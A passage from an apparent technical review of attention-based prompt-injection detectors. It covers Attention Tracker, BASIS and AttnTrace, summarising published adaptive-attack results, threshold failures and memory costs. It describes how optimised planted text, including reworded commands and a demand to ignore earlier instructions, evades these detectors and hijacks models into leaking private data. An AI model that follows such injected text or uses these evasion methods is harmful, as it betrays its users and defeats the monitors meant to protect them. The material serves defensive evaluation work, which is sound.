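A detector can also fail on new data because its threshold no longer fits. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested Attention Tracker on Open-Prompt-Injection, which Hung and colleagues had also used, and on their own collection, MMLU-PI, which is built from multiple-choice exam questions. Each attack combined a fake answer that made the task look finished, line breaks and a demand to ignore earlier instructions.

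Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 on both Open-Prompt-Injection and MMLU-PI and flagged no clean inputs. It caught every attack on Open-Prompt-Injection but missed 69% of those on MMLU-PI. Its scores separated attacks from clean inputs on both, but the threshold was too low for MMLU-PI's exam questions.

This failure is much easier to repair than the one on AgentDojo. A defender could run the detector on clean exam questions and set the threshold so that 1% of them fall below it. With an AUROC of 1.00, that threshold would catch practically every attack, and the defender wouldn't need attacked examples to choose it. On AgentDojo, a new threshold wouldn't help, because Attention Tracker's ranking was close to chance.

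The threshold problem also affects detectors that don't use attention maps. The text classifier Prompt-Guard had an AUROC of 0.92 on Open-Prompt-Injection but wrongly flagged 89% of the clean inputs.

### An attacker who can compute the focus score

Jia and colleagues then gave an attacker full access to the detector and to Qwen2-1.5B, the model that both performed the task and supplied the attention weights. The attacker searched automatically for planted text that would make the model carry out the attacker's task and also pass the detector. In the mildest version, the search could change only the separator, the words before the planted instruction. In the others, it could also rewrite the instruction, or both the instruction and its accompanying data.

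| What the search could change | Attacks missed, Open-Prompt-Injection | Attacks missed, MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary attack) | 0% | 69% |
| Separator | 66% | 100% |
| Separator and instruction | 96% | 100% |
| Separator, instruction and data | 96% | 100% |

Every attack that got past the detector also made the model give the answer the attacker wanted, so none of the missed attacks were harmless.

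The Open-Prompt-Injection results are better evidence of what the attacker gained from knowing the score, because the detector had previously caught every attack there. On MMLU-PI, the detector was already missing most attacks because of its threshold, so a rise to 100% shows little. The researchers reused only 50 cases from Open-Prompt-Injection and 25 from MMLU-PI, so 66% means 33 of 50 attacks. But a rise from no missed attacks to 33 or 48 of 50 is too large to be due to chance.

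Jia and colleagues think rewriting the instruction helps the attacker because it no longer looks like a clear instruction, although the model still follows it. This fits the earlier finding that Attention Tracker works well on deepset even when the user's instruction is a meaningless string. If the detector responds largely to text that reads like a command, an attacker can do much better against it by wording commands so that they don't read like commands.

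However, they write that the attack minimises the focus score to make the input less likely to be flagged, which contradicts the detector's rule. Attention Tracker flags inputs with low focus scores, as Kawasaki and Lee also explain, so lowering the score should make an attack easier to catch.

The formula in the same paper implies the opposite. It puts a minus sign before the focus score term, so minimising the expression raises the score, which is what an attacker needs. (The notation is also inconsistent, because the minus sign doesn't fit the paper's general definition of that term, in which a lower value means better evasion.) The results also suggest that the attack raised the score, since a search that lowered it would be unlikely to have increased the share of missed attacks from 0% to 66%. The sentence is probably a mistake, but confirming this would require checking the released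 code.

### Attacks tuned to the model but not the detector

An attacker may have studied the model carefully without knowing that a detector is in use. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested an attention tracker against attacks of this kind. They ran the test on Gemma-2-9B, an open model smaller than the company's Gemini models, because of the cost of running the method on Gemini.

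The attacks were emails meant to make an assistant send private information to the attacker. Two automated methods, beam search and actor-critic, produced the planted text. Beam search repeatedly extends candidate texts and keeps the most promising ones. In actor-critic, one component proposes changes and a second scores them. Both methods looked for text that worked on the model, and nothing in the researchers' description suggests that they also tuned the text against the tracker.

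With a threshold chosen for high detection, the tracker caught 87% of the beam-search attacks and 69% of the actor-critic attacks, with a false positive rate of 10%. A stricter threshold produced fewer false positives, but the tracker caught only some of the beam-search attacks and did poorly on the actor-critic attacks. ShieldGemma, a separate text classifier, detected the attacks well with no false positives.

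Attacks are rare, so a false positive rate of 10% is too high for most email assistants. Shi and colleagues report the highest rate they found for any single clean email, so the average may be lower.

Tuning an attack to the model doesn't always make it harder to detect. Wang and colleagues' tests on long texts included Neural Exec, which uses automated search to choose the attack's wording. Attention Tracker caught all of these attacks but missed 64% of the plain attacks in the same test. A search for text that controls the model's answer may often find text that draws a lot of attention, much as patches that target attention stand out on an image's attention map.

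Gupta and Tembey's comparison of five detectors also belongs in this category. They strengthened some of their attacks based on the model's responses, but the attacker never saw a detector's score. Attention Tracker's good results on successful attacks are therefore evidence of how it performs against attackers who don't know it is there, and provide little evidence about attackers who do.

### The developers' test of BASIS

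BASIS rejects an input only if its presence probe and its success probe both flag it, so an attacker needs to evade only one of them. Qin and colleagues gave the attacker access to the model and both probes' scores, and tried two search methods against each probe. GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. AutoDAN creates new versions of a text from earlier ones and favours readable wording.

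All of these experiments used Qwen3-8B, one task (sentiment classification) and one moderately robust prompt. Each adaptive test used 50 attacks, and there were 500 ordinary attacks.

| Attack | Worked with no defence | Worked and passed BASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.6% |
| GCG, against the success probe | 90% | 24% |
| AutoDAN, against the success probe | 100% | 0% |
| GCG, against the presence probe | 100% | 0% |
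| AutoDAN, against the presence probe | 98% | 0% |

In the worst case, 45 of the 50 optimised attacks worked on the undefended model, and BASIS stopped 33 of them. The other 12 did harm, which is 24% of the optimised attacks, compared with 0.6% of the ordinary ones. The share rose partly because more attacks got past the detector and partly because the model itself resisted most of the ordinary attacks but few of the optimised ones. Qin and colleagues conclude that BASIS still provides meaningful protection, and it did much better than Attention Tracker in Jia and colleagues' test.

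An average of 24% also understates the danger, because this attacker has the model and the scores and can test every text before sending it. If each attempt independently had a 24% chance of success, the attacker would need about four attempts on average to find a text that works, and the defender would never see the failed ones.

The zeros in the table also need some caution. If no attack in 50 gets through, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The attacks on the presence probe fooled the model almost every time, but the search may have given too little weight to evading the probe. A different balance between these two aims could change the result.

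### The developers' test of AttnTrace

AttnTrace's task is easier than a detector's because it starts from an answer that someone already knows is bad. To evade it, an attacker has to plant text that controls the answer but receives less attention than ordinary passages.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with an attacker who had full access to the model. They made the attacker's task easier by having the defender read the attention of only one layer and letting the attacker know which one. AttnTrace had to name a single passage as the source of the answer.

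The attack produced the wrong answer in 94% or 98% of cases, depending on where the optimised words went in the planted text. AttnTrace identified the right passage in all of these cases. After the researchers removed that passage, the model gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time, the same as with no attack.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two aims of making the attack work and drawing little attention. In the search they show in detail, attention on the planted text stayed at about three times the usual level for clean text as long as the attack still worked. When they searched only for text that received little attention, the share of wrong answers fell to 28% or 62%, so text seems to lose some of its influence when it avoids attention.

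However, AttnTrace also found the planted passage in all of those remaining cases, where the search only had to lower the attention. Either text can't control the answer without attracting attention, or the search was poor at lowering attention. Wang and colleagues report tracing results only for successful attacks, so the results don't show whether the failed ones escaped detection.

The researchers also tested an attack that needs no access to the model. The attacker splits an instruction into four pieces and scatters them through the text. Current models resist such scattered instructions fairly well, so the researchers had to leave out the user's instruction for this test. AttnTrace found 77 to 87% of the planted passages when it flagged five passages, and 88 to 98% when it flagged ten, though more than half of those ten were harmless.

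### Why the results differ

| Test | Model | What the attacker could use | Who ran it | Attacks that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Jia and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B | Model and focus score | Outside researchers | 66–100% |
| Attention tracker, Shi and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Model's outputs | Outside researchers | 13–31% |
| BASIS, Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Model and both probe scores | Its developers | 0–24% |
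| AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Model and attention weights | Its developers | 0% |

The percentages don't all measure the same thing. Those for Attention Tracker on Qwen2-1.5B and for BASIS include only attacks that got past the detector and also worked. Google's percentages include every missed attack, whether or not it would have worked, and were measured at a much higher false positive rate. AttnTrace raises no alarms, so it has no false positive rate.

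Some of the difference probably comes from what each method measures. Attention Tracker uses only a few heads. Planted text can influence the model through all the others, so an attacker may be able to make the selected heads look normal without weakening the attack much. The BASIS success probe reads far more heads and was trained on examples of both successful and failed attacks. Its score is therefore more closely tied to whether the attack works, which the attacker can't give up. But the probe still combines the heads into one number, so a value that suggests an attack in one head can be offset by a normal-looking value in another.

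AttnTrace benefits from comparing passages with one another. To evade it, an attacker has to make the planted text look less important than harmless passages that contributed nothing to the answer, so reaching a fixed score isn't enough. A detector that has to decide before the model answers can't make this comparison.

Model size may matter too. Jia and colleagues attacked a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the two methods that resisted better ran on models with 8 billion. A smaller model might be easier to control with odd-looking text, and searching it takes less compute. But no two tests share a model, so nobody can separate the effect of size from that of the detector. Running the same search against Attention Tracker and BASIS on Qwen3-8B would be a simple way to find out.

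Developers have less reason than outsiders to keep improving an attack on their own method, and outsiders often broke earlier image defences that had passed their developers' adaptive tests. But outsiders aren't always neutral. Five of the six researchers behind the 2025 evaluation had also developed DataSentinel, a competing detector, and one of those five, Jinyuan Jia, is also an author of AttnTrace. The results for BASIS and AttnTrace will be more convincing if a group with no stake in either method tries to break them.

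### What it costs to read the weights

All these methods need attention weights, which a company that rents access to a language model over the internet normally can't get. The model's owner can get them, but storing them takes extra memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests at 2,048 tokens, storing the full attention matrices raised peak memory to 9.6 gigabytes, while the classifier that read the model's internal states needed 2.2 gigabytes.

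The memory needed to store full attention maps grows with the square of the input length. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so an input of 2,048 tokens produces about 4.3 billion weights, or 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. An input ten times as long would need about 860 gigabytes. But Attention Tracker, AttnDA and BASIS use only the last token's row, which would take about 42 megabytes for all heads at the longer length. The memory problem is therefore mostly a software problem, and Kawasaki and Lee leave a more memory-efficient version to future work. They tested only two parts of AgentDojo because they ran short of memory.

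AttnTrace can't avoid the overhead as easily, because it needs the attention from every token of the answer. On a 30,000-token input, a plain average of the attention weights took 74.8 gigabytes of memory, while AttnTrace took 39.9 because it processes only 40% of the passages at a time. It takes 10 to 20 seconds on a typical input, which is acceptable for investigating an attack afterward but slow for an agent that has to act immediately. Wang and colleagues estimate that each random selection of passages takes about one second, and a defender with enough processors could run the selections in parallel.

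Attention Tracker and AttnDA add only a few milliseconds because they reuse a computation the model already performs. By contrast, Kawasaki and Lee point to one defence that runs the model a second time at every agent step and another that needs 10 to 50 runs per request.

The defender must also know exactly which tokens belong to the instruction and which to the data. For some models, Hung and colleagues' published code inserted an extra token at the start of the input, which shifted every later position by one. The code also miscounted the lengths of the instruction and the data. Kawasaki and Lee corrected both errors before running their tests. Their results on deepset stayed close to the original ones, so the errors can't have mattered much there.

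Newer models such as Qwen3.6 have ordinary attention in only ten layers, so a detector needs less memory. But planted text can influence the answer through the other layers without appearing in any attention map. Attention Tracker still did well on successful attacks against this model, so ten layers were enough to detect attacks that weren't designed to avoid them.
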